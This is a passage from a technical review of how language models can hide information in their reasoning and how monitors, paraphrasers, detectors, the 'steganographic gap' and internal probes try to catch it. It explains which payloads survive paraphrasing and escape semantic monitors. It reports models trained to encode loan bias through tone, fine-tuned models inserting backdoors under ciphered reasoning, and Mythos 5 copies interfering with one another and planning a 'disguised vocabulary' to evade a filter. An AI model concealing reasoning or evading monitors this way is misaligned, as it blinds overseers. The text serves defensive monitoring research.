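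Changing one token can also change the colours of later tokens, because each token's colour depends on the tokens before it. If the colour depends on two earlier tokens, the token and those two have to survive together. A paraphrase that keeps half the tokens at random leaves, on average, only one in eight of these three-token groups intact. If the colour depends on four earlier tokens, only one in 32 of the five-token groups stays intact.

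*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several watermarks against synonym replacement and paraphrasing. After 30% of the eligible words were replaced with synonyms, most of the watermarks were still detected more than 85% of the time in long enough texts, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. None could be detected reliably after GPT-3.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, paraphrased the whole text. The detection rate for the paper's own watermark fell below 10%. The versions that depended on more of the preceding tokens lost more of their signal, as the calculation above would suggest.

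More survived in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), where one paraphrase by a small Qwen model reduced detection to 34.9% for one writer and 57.0% for another, while at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts triggered the detector. If marked and unmarked texts are equally common, the detector's output in the 57% case still gives about a third of a bit per text. That is very little, but a receiver could combine this information across many texts.

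Repeating the paraphrase makes a watermark harder to detect. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports detection rates of 25% and 32% for two watermarks after one paraphrase, and 12% and 17% after three, which would take about three times as long. The rates fell to 0% and 3% when the rewriter had access to the detector or the secret key and kept the least detectable of eight versions. A developer looking for an unknown code doesn't have that access.

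In *Vaporizer* (2026), a small study with 100 prompts, paraphrasing defeated every watermark tested, but each successful removal damaged the text's meaning, readability or grammar. The loan summaries showed the same trade-off. Watermark designers have found that tying a watermark to the text's meaning makes it harder to remove. The watermark in *OpenStamp* (2026), for example, became easier to remove without the part that links it to meaning.

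Tests on watermarks probably overstate how well paraphrasing would remove information hidden by a determined sender. A model reading its own notes could tolerate many errors, but a watermark detector has to keep false alarms rare. A hidden code can also be tailored to the subject of the text, which most watermarks can't be because they have to work on any text. In *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025) built steganography meant to survive rewording, to help people get around censorship.

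### Whether anyone has repeated the measurement

Nobody seems to have fully repeated the 2023 experiment on current models. The closest work is *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, hid one of eight values in each sentence. The decoder got 95.7% of the values right before paraphrasing and 54.8% after, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The paper puts the capacity at about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after.

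The figures of 14 and 3 aren't comparable, because the newer paper's formula combines a payload size per kilobyte with a success rate per sentence. If both are per sentence, with three bits in each sentence, the capacity falls from 2.6 bits to 0.7. The study also used only one code and excerpts from one novel, and its figures include no score for paraphrase quality.

The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte comes from testing six schemes against one paraphraser from 2023, so a developer shouldn't use it as a limit for a current model. A useful repeat of the test would let a current model practise against the paraphraser beforehand, use chains of thought of realistic length, and check whether paraphrasing preserves the facts. It should also report how often a whole payload gets through, since an average of 2 bits per answer could mean that every answer leaks about 2 bits or that an occasional answer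 leaks the whole payload.

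## What monitors that read for meaning can and cannot see

A semantic monitor misses payloads that leave the meaning alone. The formula that split a text's entropy between its standard form and everything else shows how much room they have, once meaning takes the place of the standard form. Let T be a text and M its meaning. If the text settles the meaning, so that M is a function of T, then

H(T) = H(M) + H(T | M).

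The proof uses the chain rule for entropy, which *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) gives as H(U,V) = H(U) + H(V|U). The entropy of a pair is the entropy of one member plus the uncertainty that remains about the other once the first is known. For a text T and its meaning M, H(T,M) = H(T) + H(M|T), and H(M|T) is zero because the text determines its meaning. The rule also gives H(T,M) = H(M) + H(T|M), so H(T) = H(M) + H(T|M).

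Suppose a model answers a question with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" a quarter of the time and "Rome" a quarter of the time. The entropy of the text is 1.5 bits. The answer means Paris three quarters of the time and Rome a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the meaning is 0.81 bits. The other 0.69 bits come from the two ways of saying Paris.

A semantic monitor looks only at M, so it cannot see the second term, H(T|M). A perfect paraphraser preserves M and produces new text that depends only on M, so it removes the second term completely but keeps the first.

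Suppose an answer has 600 bits of entropy. The question allows eight equally good plans, so the choice among them accounts for log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the wording accounts for the other 597. A perfect paraphrase removes those 597 bits, or 99.5% of the total, but the 3 bits survive, and 43 such answers could carry a 128-bit encryption key. In 2026, Zhou and May found that information carried by content does survive paraphrasing that preserves meaning, and *Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues) separately found the same.

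The monitor can read which plan the answer recommends, so in one sense it has those 3 bits. But it has no information that the fifth plan stands for something else. If all eight plans are harmless, reading them more carefully won't help. A semantic monitor can catch a payload in the content only if the content itself contains some sign of it.

### Measuring the share that meaning carries

Researchers already estimate H(M) to find questions on which a model is unsure of the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same, adds up the probabilities within each group and takes the entropy over the groups. The result is zero if the model says "Paris" in ten different ways, and 3.3 bits if it names ten cities equally often. A developer could use the same calculation to estimate how large a payload the content could carry.

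*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) defines meaning as a function of the text in the context of a particular prompt, so semantic entropy is measured for a particular question rather than for a model as a whole. How much information the content can hide therefore has to be estimated separately for each kind of task. A request for a business plan, for example, has many more acceptable answers than an arithmetic problem, which has only one.

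The estimate gets worse as texts get longer. The sampled answers may be a very small fraction of the possible ones, so the sample leaves out rare meanings. With chains of thought thousands of tokens long, probably no two samples would mean exactly the same thing, and the method would put each in its own group.

Working token by token doesn't solve this. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* shows that adding up the semantic entropy of each symbol, given the exact symbols before it, can produce less than the semantic entropy of the whole sequence. This is because the exact earlier words make what comes next more predictable than their meaning alone would. A ceiling on the payload calculated this way may therefore be too low.

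### Where meaning stops

The formula is exact for any fixed rule about which texts have the same meaning, but the rule determines how the total, H(T), is divided between meaning and wording. If every change of word counts as a change of meaning, H(M) equals H(T) and the wording has no room for hidden information. If the rule considers only whether a text approves or rejects a loan, H(M) is at most one bit and the rest of H(T) counts as wording.

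Researchers have not agreed on a definition of semantic entropy, and *Beyond Transmitting Bits* (2022) reviews several. Carnap and Bar-Hillel proposed one in 1952 that relies on the logic of a language. A later definition depends on the reader's experience of language and knowledge of the world, and others depend on the task.

Automatic methods for grouping texts by meaning often test whether each of two texts implies the other. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human rater's. Two versions of the implication test and a third method based on numerical representations of meaning scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement, where 1 would be perfect. Some disagreement is probably unavoidable because meaning can shift gradually, as from "twelve years" to "about twelve years" to "just over a decade",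 and any grouping rule has to draw a line somewhere.

In practice, a developer needs to know how the monitor's rule for what counts as meaning compares with the paraphraser's, which doesn't require the true definition of meaning. A monitor's instructions largely determine what it checks. *OwlSight* (2026), for example, describes a monitor that accepts descriptions of its targets in ordinary language and covers 11 categories of monitoring. A paraphraser usually has instructions to keep every detail. Details that the paraphraser keeps and the monitor doesn't check get past both.

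Let M₁ be what the monitor considers and M₂ what the paraphraser keeps. If M₁ is a coarser version of M₂, the total splits into three parts:

H(T) = H(M₁) + H(M₂ | M₁) + H(T | M₂).

If the monitor in the 600-bit example checks only whether the plan is harmful, it gets the same answer for all eight plans, so H(M₁) is zero. The paraphraser removes the 597 bits of wording but leaves the middle term, 3 bits, unchanged. A paraphraser that kept less detail would shrink the middle term, but it might damage facts the reader needs. Giving the monitor more questions would let it detect more of the detail, though it could detect a choice without identifying what it signals.

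### Content that a weaker model can't replace

A rewriter could also replace some of the content, for instance by swapping one good plan for another. A model weaker than the writer often can't do this, as the examples of the large prime and the two function calls in the discussion of paraphrasing show. Roger and Greenblatt divide such failures into limits on what the paraphraser can generate and limits on what it can understand.

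A generation failure occurs when the paraphraser understands the text but can't write an equally good alternative. If the writer explains an abstract concept with an example, the choice of example may carry hidden information. To remove it, the paraphraser has to build a new explanation around a different example, which may be too hard for the weaker model.

The large prime is a more extreme case. By the prime number theorem, there are about 2¹⁰¹³ 1,024-bit primes, so the choice of one could carry about 1,013 bits. That is more than the 783 bits of entropy in an average Llama-2 answer to a general instruction.

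With the function calls, the paraphraser fails because it doesn't understand the code well enough. If two calls work in either order, their order can carry one bit. A paraphraser that can't tell whether the order matters has to either leave the bit in place or risk introducing a bug.

Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising such choices, for instance by insisting on a standard prime. The remedy also applies to the choice of examples. An evaluator might mark an answer down for not using the standard example of a phenomenon, such as the first one on its Wikipedia page. A choice carries no information if only one option is acceptable, but a choice among eight standard primes can still carry three bits.

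This seems sensible for code and numbers but less so for explanations, where the standard example isn't always the most helpful one. A published list also works only for cryptographic methods that can share a public prime. Others need a secret one, and for those it would be safer to have a trusted program generate the prime, so that the writer never chooses it.

Roger and Greenblatt tested penalties for answers that looked suspicious, but not for content that is merely hard to replace. Penalties during training could also push a model towards choices the evaluator doesn't check, as when the small models in the forbidden-word experiments found substitutes. Rejecting flagged answers at deployment, without training the model on the rejections, would create less of that pressure.

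### A hidden cue that any model could read

Reading for meaning works well when the payload is in something a reader naturally notices, as an experiment in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* shows. The researchers reused the loan task from their paraphrasing tests but trained a model, Qwen-2.5-7B, differently. They had biased the data so that English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The legitimate rule, that income should exceed expenses, gave the right prediction only 70% of the time.

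The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the model to use a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh applicants, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The trained model reached about 90% accuracy, so its summaries carried information that was not in the applicants' finances.

They then gave the original, untrained model the summaries, together with applications with the nationality deleted. It predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time, as often as the trained model did in the same test. The summaries helped the untrained model more, because it did worse without them. The trained model was conveying the decision through a gloomy or cheerful tone that any capable reader could recognize, not through a private code.

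But the result depended on the question. When the researchers asked both models for the applicant's nationality, the trained model was right 44% of the time and the untrained one 46%. Neither did better than guessing, even after the researchers tried to improve the prompt. The trained model had learned to vary its tone with nationality but couldn't infer the nationality from the tone. A monitor asked only whether the summary revealed the applicant's nationality would have found nothing wrong.

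An auditor with the nationalities on file could detect the bias more easily. Comparing the tone of a few hundred summaries of English and Welsh applications should reveal it, even if no single summary looks unfair. Checking each summary against its application would also help, since a gloomy account of a healthy budget is suspicious on its own.

The same approach probably suits the two content codes that survived paraphrasing almost intact in the paper's other loan tests. In one, the model wrote sceptical summaries for Welsh applicants, complaining about missing information, such as a credit history, that the application form had never asked for. In the other, it described the same qualifications as a strength for English applicants and as a sign of overqualification for Welsh ones. Paraphrasing does little to remove these codes because it preserves the slant. A reader who has the original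 application could find the invented complaints fairly easily. The reinterpreted qualifications are harder to detect, because either reading might be reasonable for one applicant and the pattern would appear only across many.

A model may also use a readable code only early in training. The paper notes that in an earlier version of this experiment, run by Farquhar and colleagues, the model first used tone and then, after much more training, moved to a private code that was more useful to it than to an untrained model. In the later experiment, the model used only a readable code, which the researchers attribute to differences in model capability and training stability. A developer who finds that an outside model can read every cue should therefore repeat the test as training continues.

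### Strange wording as a warning sign

Monitors can also flag text because it looks strange, whatever it means. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* argues that this approach can miss hidden content that looks entirely normal and can flag odd text that is a harmless by-product of training. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models, so there is no common standard to compare a text with.

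OpenAI's o3 is the best-known example of a model whose reasoning is oddly worded. Schoen and colleagues published examples of its reasoning in 2025, and *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes its language as a distinct dialect that uses unusual terms in non-standard ways. A comment on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter thinks o3's language drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for continuing to write like a person. They doubt that o3 learned to write this way because it was more efficient than English, since an efficient language wouldn't repeat a word.

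Drift is a plausible explanation for o3's odd words. Their repetition is evidence against a compact shorthand, but not against a code meant to survive damage, which would repeat itself on purpose. The wording alone can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers who ran the loan experiment say it is unclear whether the words were benign.

Sometimes the oddness doesn't come from the model's training. Jose reported in 2025 that reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, sometimes wrote illegible chains of thought. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with the same code but with a different company hosting the model. GPT-4o again graded R1's reasoning on 100 hard science questions, with three attempts at each.

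| | Original host | New host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

On the questions where the original chains had been most illegible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's answers. The most likely explanation is that the first host was running R1 badly, which damaged both its reasoning and its answers. Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper had not properly supported some of its claims. Jose also pointed out that illegible reasoning could still help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would have helped more. That is a reasonable point, but it needs evidence from a correctly hosted model.

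Anthropic has reported odd reasoning in its own models, where a faulty outside host is not an obvious explanation. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, says the model's reasoning was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon and clipped phrasing, and on rare occasions was almost completely illegible. The most extreme cases came from a card puzzle used in training. The model began in understandable language, drifted into invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, and usually returned to a normal style just before it used a tool or replied to a person.

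The printed excerpt is very hard to follow, but it reads more like the private notes of someone who is stuck than like a disguise. It is full of card names, arrows and complaints about running out of free spaces, all of which fit the puzzle. Even if nothing is disguised, a monitor that can't follow such notes can't follow the reasoning.

Despite its denser style, Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at concealing its intentions in tests where a model had to pursue a secret aim while another model read its reasoning. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that this newer model was among the most capable the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This finding matters more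 than the jargon for spotting deliberate concealment, because a model with that kind of control could presumably keep its reasoning looking ordinary.

The June system card also describes an episode in which models set out to change their wording. Several copies of Mythos 5 that were working on maths problems had ended up sharing a directory by accident, and they began shutting down each other's programs. Some copies wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning and stopping them, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic's monitoring found the episode. The models had stated their plan in plain words, which semantic monitors are good at catching. It would be harder to notice a model that changed its vocabulary without saying so.

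A strange passage does little to prove that a chain of thought contains a code. Suppose, for illustration, that one chain in 1,000 contains a code, that half of the coded chains look odd, and that 5% of ordinary chains look odd too. Out of 100,000 chains, 50 would be odd and contain a code, while 4,995 would be odd but contain no code. Only about 1% of the odd chains would contain a code, and the other 50 coded chains would look normal.

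Odd text is still worth recording. Schulz and colleagues found that models learn openly illegible codes far more easily than disguised ones, so a model drifting towards private reasoning might well write strangely before it learned to hide its reasoning in normal-looking text. A monitor can sometimes still handle odd text. *OwlSight* reports that its monitor kept working on compressed and obfuscated reasoning. A developer who finds strange text can first check that the model is running correctly, then test whether the monitor can still answer its questions about the passage. If it can't, there is a gap in monitoring, whether or not the text contains a code.

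A monitor can also fail to understand text that looks normal. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* lists "alien reasoning", in which the model uses concepts and rules of thumb that people don't have, as one way a chain of thought could become unreadable. Every word might be familiar and nothing deliberately hidden, but the monitor still wouldn't understand what the model was planning. Neither a paraphraser nor a decoding key would fix that, because the difficulty is in the meaning.

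## Detecting a hidden code

A hidden code can leave evidence even when nothing in the text looks strange. It may change how often certain words appear, and it makes the text more useful to a reader who knows the code than to one who doesn't. A model that hides a secret must also represent it in its internal numbers while it writes. Depending on the sign, a developer needs a sample of ordinary text, a trusted second model or access to the suspect model's weights to look for it.

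### Comparing a text with ordinary text

Steganalysis is the search for hidden messages, usually by comparing suspect text with ordinary text. Yan and colleagues describe the standard tool as a classifier that gives each text a score and labels it coded if the score passes a threshold. The classifier only has to detect that a feature of the text, such as the number of improbable words, would be unusual if nothing were hidden. It doesn't have to recover the message.

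The amount of text needed to detect a code depends on the relative entropy, Cachin's measure of how far coded text differs from ordinary text. With a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing a code shrinks roughly as 2⁻ⁿᴰ for n tokens with a relative entropy of D bits each. At 0.001 bits per token, the miss rate halves with every 1,000 tokens, so bringing it down to 1% takes roughly 6,600 tokens (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 halvings). At 0.041 bits per token, the distortion of the Meteor scheme in the comparison of hiding methods, about 160 tokens are enough, while at zero the code can't be detected with any amount of text.

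The estimate of 6,600 tokens is too low, because the formula describes very long texts and ignores how strict the false-alarm limit is. If each token adds a little evidence and the total is roughly normally distributed, holding both misses and false alarms to 1% takes about 15,600 tokens.

Codes are much harder to detect in short texts. Suppose half of a set of 100-token answers carry a code with the same relative entropy of 0.001 bits per token. By Pinsker's inequality, no detector that judges one answer at a time can be right more than about 59% of the time. This is another reason to pool a suspected writer's answers before testing them.

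These calculations assume that the detector has the exact probability distributions of both kinds of text. Real detectors have to learn the difference from examples, so they can do much worse.

### How well detectors work

Most published detectors come from a line of research older than today's models. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 detectors and listed only five that suit large language models. One of the five works by giving ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asking it whether a new sentence contains a hidden message. Of the 60, 46 were tested on a collection of tweets from 2009, and 43 on film reviews from 2011.

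How these tests are usually built is a bigger problem than their age. Researchers generally use human sentences as the ordinary text and make the coded text by having a model continue the openings of those sentences. A detector can then score well by recognising machine writing, without finding anything specific to the code. This doesn't help a developer whose ordinary text also comes from a model.

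In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) avoided this problem by comparing a model's coded answers with its own ordinary ones. They took 104 answers from two small open models and made three coded versions of each. One version hid a bit in nearly every token by steering the model's choices, another hid one to four bits per answer in the choice of synonyms, and the third hid eight bits in invisible characters. The main detector used two other small models to measure how improbable each text was, and it also used a few other features. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters. They tested the main detector only on topics missing from its training data.

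They also cleaned the answers that the detector flagged, by rewriting them or stripping their invisible characters. The table shows how many of the 104 payloads this destroyed at two settings of the detector, and how many it would destroy if every answer were cleaned. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random coded answer a higher score than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

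| | AUROC | Strict setting | Sensitive setting | Every answer cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payload in token choices | 0.99 | 51 | 104 | 104 |
| Payload in synonyms | 0.73 | 1 | 72 | 103 |
| Payload in invisible characters | 1.00 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Ordinary answers altered | | 1 | 35 | 104 |

Rewriting every answer destroyed 103 of the 104 synonym payloads, but rewriting only the answers that the detector flagged at its strict setting destroyed just one. Using the sensitive setting destroyed many more, but it also altered a third of the ordinary answers. A developer who is able to paraphrase every answer should do that instead of paraphrasing only the flagged ones.

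The synonym code was hard to detect because it changed the text so little. A detector trained only on synonym payloads had an AUROC of only 0.74, so training on several codes at once was not the main reason for the low score. The code in token choices, where detection reached 0.99, was an easy case because hiding a bit in nearly every token distorts the text heavily. Better schemes cause almost no distortion. Yan and Murawaki asked three people to distinguish texts written with their distortion-free scheme from ordinary output, and on GPT-2 text they were right 47.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

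Uneven detection also lets a sender switch to a code that is caught less often. In a small follow-up with 48 answers, Dimgba and Williams simulated senders who switched between the token and synonym codes whenever a message failed to arrive. By the last round, these senders were delivering 19 bits in total, against 10 for senders who repeated their first attempt. The difference was in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

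All of these detectors were trained on examples of the codes they were meant to detect. Text on new topics is a fairly mild test, and the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work on a code it wasn't trained on.

### Why reasoning has no clean sample

When an attacker's program picks a model's tokens, a developer with a trusted copy of the model can use the model's own probabilities as an exact standard of comparison. The developer has no such standard for a code that the model learned in training. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* points out that collecting a clean sample of reasoning is circular, because the developer would already need to know which chains of thought contain a code.

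The obvious substitutes for text known to be free of the code all have problems. Other chains of thought from the same model may contain the same code, so comparing them may not reveal it. Another model's reasoning differs for many reasons unrelated to a code. An earlier version of the same model, from before the training suspected of introducing the code, is a closer match, but training is supposed to change how a model reasons, so a difference may not indicate a code.

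*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning also shifts the statistics of a model's output, so a shift alone doesn't show that a model was trained to hide payloads. A statistical test can establish that two collections of text differ, but not that a hidden code caused the difference.

A developer can partly avoid the need for a clean sample by comparing suspect texts with each other. For example, they could run the model many times on the same unrelated task, give it one of two secrets at random each time, and check whether the wording differs between the two groups. Any reliable difference would mean that the secret had affected the text. This test could reveal a simple fixed code, but not a well-designed one that uses a key to scramble the payload. The developer also has to guess what the model might hide.

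### Measuring how much a text helps each reader

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues) proposes detecting a hidden code by what readers can do with the text. A model has little reason to hide information that nobody will use. If the information is useful, the text should help a reader who knows the code more than an equally able reader who doesn't. That difference can exist even when coded and ordinary text have identical statistics.

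Their starting point is usable information. Suppose a reader has to answer a question X whose correct answer is Y, and may also see a text Z. Let U(Y | X) be the best average score that readers of a given kind can reach from the question alone, and U(Y | X, Z) the best they can reach with the text as well. The usable information in the text is the improvement:

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

An essay in French contains information in the ordinary sense, but none that someone who reads only English can use. The developer can choose any score they care about. If they choose accuracy, usable information is the gain in percentage points.

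The method compares two readers. The receiver is the model suspected of knowing the code. For a chain of thought, it is the same model that wrote the text. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same questions with and without the text, using the same prompts, and have to answer immediately. The steganographic gap is the difference between their gains, and the normalised gap expresses it as a share of the receiver's gain:

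gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

In one of the paper's experiments, a text raised the receiver's accuracy by 0.52 and the sentinel's by 0.37. The gap is 0.15, and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29, so 29% of the receiver's gain was unavailable to the sentinel. A normalised gap of 0 means that both readers gained equally, and 1 means that only the receiver gained.

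Subtracting each reader's score without the text is essential because one reader may already be better at the questions. The normalised gap is divided by the receiver's gain, so it can mislead when that gain is small. In the loan experiment where a model conveyed decisions through tone, the receiver gained only 0.11 and the sentinel about twice as much. This gave a normalised gap of −1.00, although the raw difference was about 11 percentage points.

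The gap measures how useful the hidden information is, so it doesn't depend directly on the number of bits. A single bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important question. A payload that has nothing to do with the question produces no gap, however long it is, so the method would miss a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a text.

### Testing the measure on planted codes

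Anwar and colleagues first checked that the gap grows as a text becomes harder to read. Qwen2.5-14B wrote reasoning for school maths problems and other tasks. The receiver always got the original, while the sentinel got a version with some words in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Before encoding the text, the researchers spelled out numbers, because ROT13 leaves digits unchanged.

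The table gives the normalised gap on the maths problems, calculated from the paper's results. One sentinel was the same model as the receiver, and the other was a smaller model from the same family.

| Share of words in cipher | Sentinel: Qwen2.5-14B | Sentinel: Qwen2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| 25% | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

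With a matched sentinel, the gap starts near zero and rises steadily. The gaps in the other column are negative because the smaller model is weaker at maths. It solved only 15% of the problems without help, compared with 32% for the receiver, so it gained more from readable reasoning. With a quarter of the words in cipher, this larger gain cancelled out the real difference in what the two models could read, which means a weak sentinel can miss a partial code.

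The receiver never had to read a cipher in this test, so the test checks the measure's arithmetic more than its ability to catch a model using one. The next experiment used models that had learned codewords themselves, and the task was again to track a coin through a series of flips. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another to use two codewords for each side, adding "East" and "West". A third model learned the task without codewords.

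| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

The second row is the case with gains of 0.52 and 0.37. In both of the middle two rows, the sentinel is missing two of the receiver's codewords, but the gaps are very different. A sentinel that already had "Sun" and "Moon" could apparently do much better with the rest. Counting the unknown words in a text would be a poor substitute for testing how well a reader can handle them.

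In the most realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while solving programming problems and inserting a backdoor, a hidden flaw triggered by a particular secret input. Both readers were asked to identify the secret input, so the audit concerned the harmful part of the work. The researchers left out any text that gave the secret in plain words.

With GPT-5 as the sentinel, the normalised gap rose from 0.32 after 2,000 training examples to 0.65 after 5,000 and 1.00 after 6,000. The last figure is misleading on its own. Between 5,000 and 6,000 examples, the receiver's gain fell from 0.87 to 0.24, so the raw gap shrank from 0.56 to 0.24. The normalised gap still reached its maximum because GPT-5 gained nothing from the text. A developer should look at both versions of the gap, along with the receiver's own gain.

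The choice of sentinel also mattered here. Unmodified GPT-4.1 could read much of the cipher, and at 5,000 examples it gave a normalised gap of only 0.10. A developer using only this sentinel might have concluded that there was almost nothing to find.

The researchers also measured the gap for the six codes they had planted in loan summaries to test paraphrasing. The receiver made the right decision every time, while a sentinel trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries was right 48% to 74% of the time. The gaps ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points, including for the two content codes that had survived paraphrasing almost intact.

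Part of the largest gap was an artefact. The summaries with coded headings were much longer than the ones the sentinel had trained on, and it tended to approve every loan. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and the gap shrank accordingly. Another large gap, for the code that used invented complaints, didn't shrink this way, because the complaints misled the sentinel but the receiver had learned to ignore them.

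### Helping the sentinel catch up

If the gap measures what the sentinel can't decode, it should shrink when the sentinel gets better at decoding. Anwar and colleagues tested this by making sentinels reason for longer about the coin-flip texts with two codewords. Whenever a sentinel was about to stop, the researchers added the word "Wait" to its reasoning, until it had used a set number of tokens. The gap shrank as that number increased. The sentinels also worked out more often that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails, which is good evidence that they were decoding the text and not just calculating the answer themselves.

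This check takes little compute and can be applied to any positive gap, although a two-word code is about as easy as a code can be. If extra thinking closes the gap, a monitor could probably read the text with more effort.

The researchers also trained a paraphraser to close the gap by turning the text into something the sentinel could use, without changing what the receiver got from it. An ordinary paraphraser, by contrast, tries to destroy a code. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on texts from the model with four codewords, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it whenever the receiver changed its answer.

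The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06 as the sentinel's gain rose from 0.04 to 0.48 and the receiver's stayed at 0.51. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers left the gap at 0.91, and the other rewriting strategies tested left it at 0.70 or more.

A paraphraser like this could translate a suspect chain of thought so that a monitor could see what the model was reasoning about. But training it requires questions with known answers and a receiver that uses the code consistently enough for the paraphraser to learn it. The method worked on one small code that the researchers had taught the receiver, and it may not carry over to a code that a model had developed for a different purpose.

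### What the gap can miss

The method requires that the developer can replay the text to several models and have them make decisions in a test environment without real consequences. This is usually possible for a chain of thought. The hidden information must also have an immediate effect. If a model stores something now and acts on it only weeks later, an audit of its immediate answers will find no gap.

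A more basic difficulty is choosing the question, because the same text can look almost entirely readable under one question and almost entirely hidden under another. In another test with ROT13, the researchers left the digits readable. In some texts they also planted remarks suggesting that the model knew it was being evaluated. With every word of the maths reasoning in cipher, the normalised gap was about 0.01 for predicting the answer, because the digits were enough, and 0.99 for spotting the planted remarks.

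Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, some payload produces no gap on any of them, even when the receiver and the sentinel differ only in their knowledge of the key. But such a payload has to be unrelated to every question on the list. So a developer worried about backdoors and leaked passwords can ask about both directly, and a payload that helps with either should produce a gap.

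A payload can also be useless until its reader learns something else. Suppose a hidden bit records whether the answer to a yes-or-no question matches a random bit stored in a file. A receiver who knows the code needs the file to work out the answer, because the hidden bit alone is no better than a coin flip. An audit that leaves out the file will find no gap, although the deployed model may be able to open the file. Test conditions therefore need to match deployment closely, which is difficult for agents that browse the web or use many tools.

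The definition refers to the best that each reader could do, but an experiment records only what the readers did with the prompts they were given, so a poor prompt for the sentinel makes the measured gap too large and a poor prompt for the receiver makes it too small. A negative gap doesn't prove that a code is gone. After the aggressive paraphrase, for example, the "employment" and "job" code had a gap of −32 percentage points, but the receiver could still have beaten chance by reversing its decisions.

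A receiver might also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than in most tests, because the model would have to match the sentinel's performance without knowing what that performance is. Ignoring its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious. They suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels at once.

For the most capable models, finding a good sentinel is probably the hardest requirement to meet. A positive gap means that the receiver could use something in the text that the sentinel couldn't. The text may contain a hidden code, or the receiver may simply understand the subject better. The researchers recommend trying sentinels of increasing ability, since a gap that persists with very able ones is stronger evidence of a code. But the sentinel can be no more able than the best model the developer trusts, so if the suspect model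 is well beyond that level, a gap could still have either cause.

### Reading the payload inside the model

A model that hides a secret in its answer has to keep the secret available while it chooses each word. Its internal numbers may therefore reveal the secret even when the text doesn't. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) looked for the secret with probes, small models trained to read a particular quantity from a larger model's internal numbers.

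The researchers considered a company that downloads an open model to keep its data private, without knowing that someone has trained the model to leak. The model encodes secrets from its prompts in harmless-looking public text, which the attacker can decode. To simulate this, the researchers fine-tuned five open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to hide a four-character (32-bit) secret in 32 tokens. The models got about 97% of the individual bits right and conveyed the whole secret in 38% to 62% of answers. Their average scores on six standard benchmarks fell by only 0.8 to 6.4 points.

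The probe estimates the direction that represents the secret in the space of numbers the model uses for words. It doesn't classify answers as coded or uncoded. The researchers scored each estimate by how closely it lined up with the true direction, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. They compared the average score with the result of the same procedure on the model before fine-tuning.

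Detecting a leak with probes requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, because any model that reads a secret in its prompt represents it to some extent. A leaking model represents it in a form that is easier to read out. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, linear probes on the later layers recovered the secret up to 33% more accurately from fine-tuned models than from the originals.

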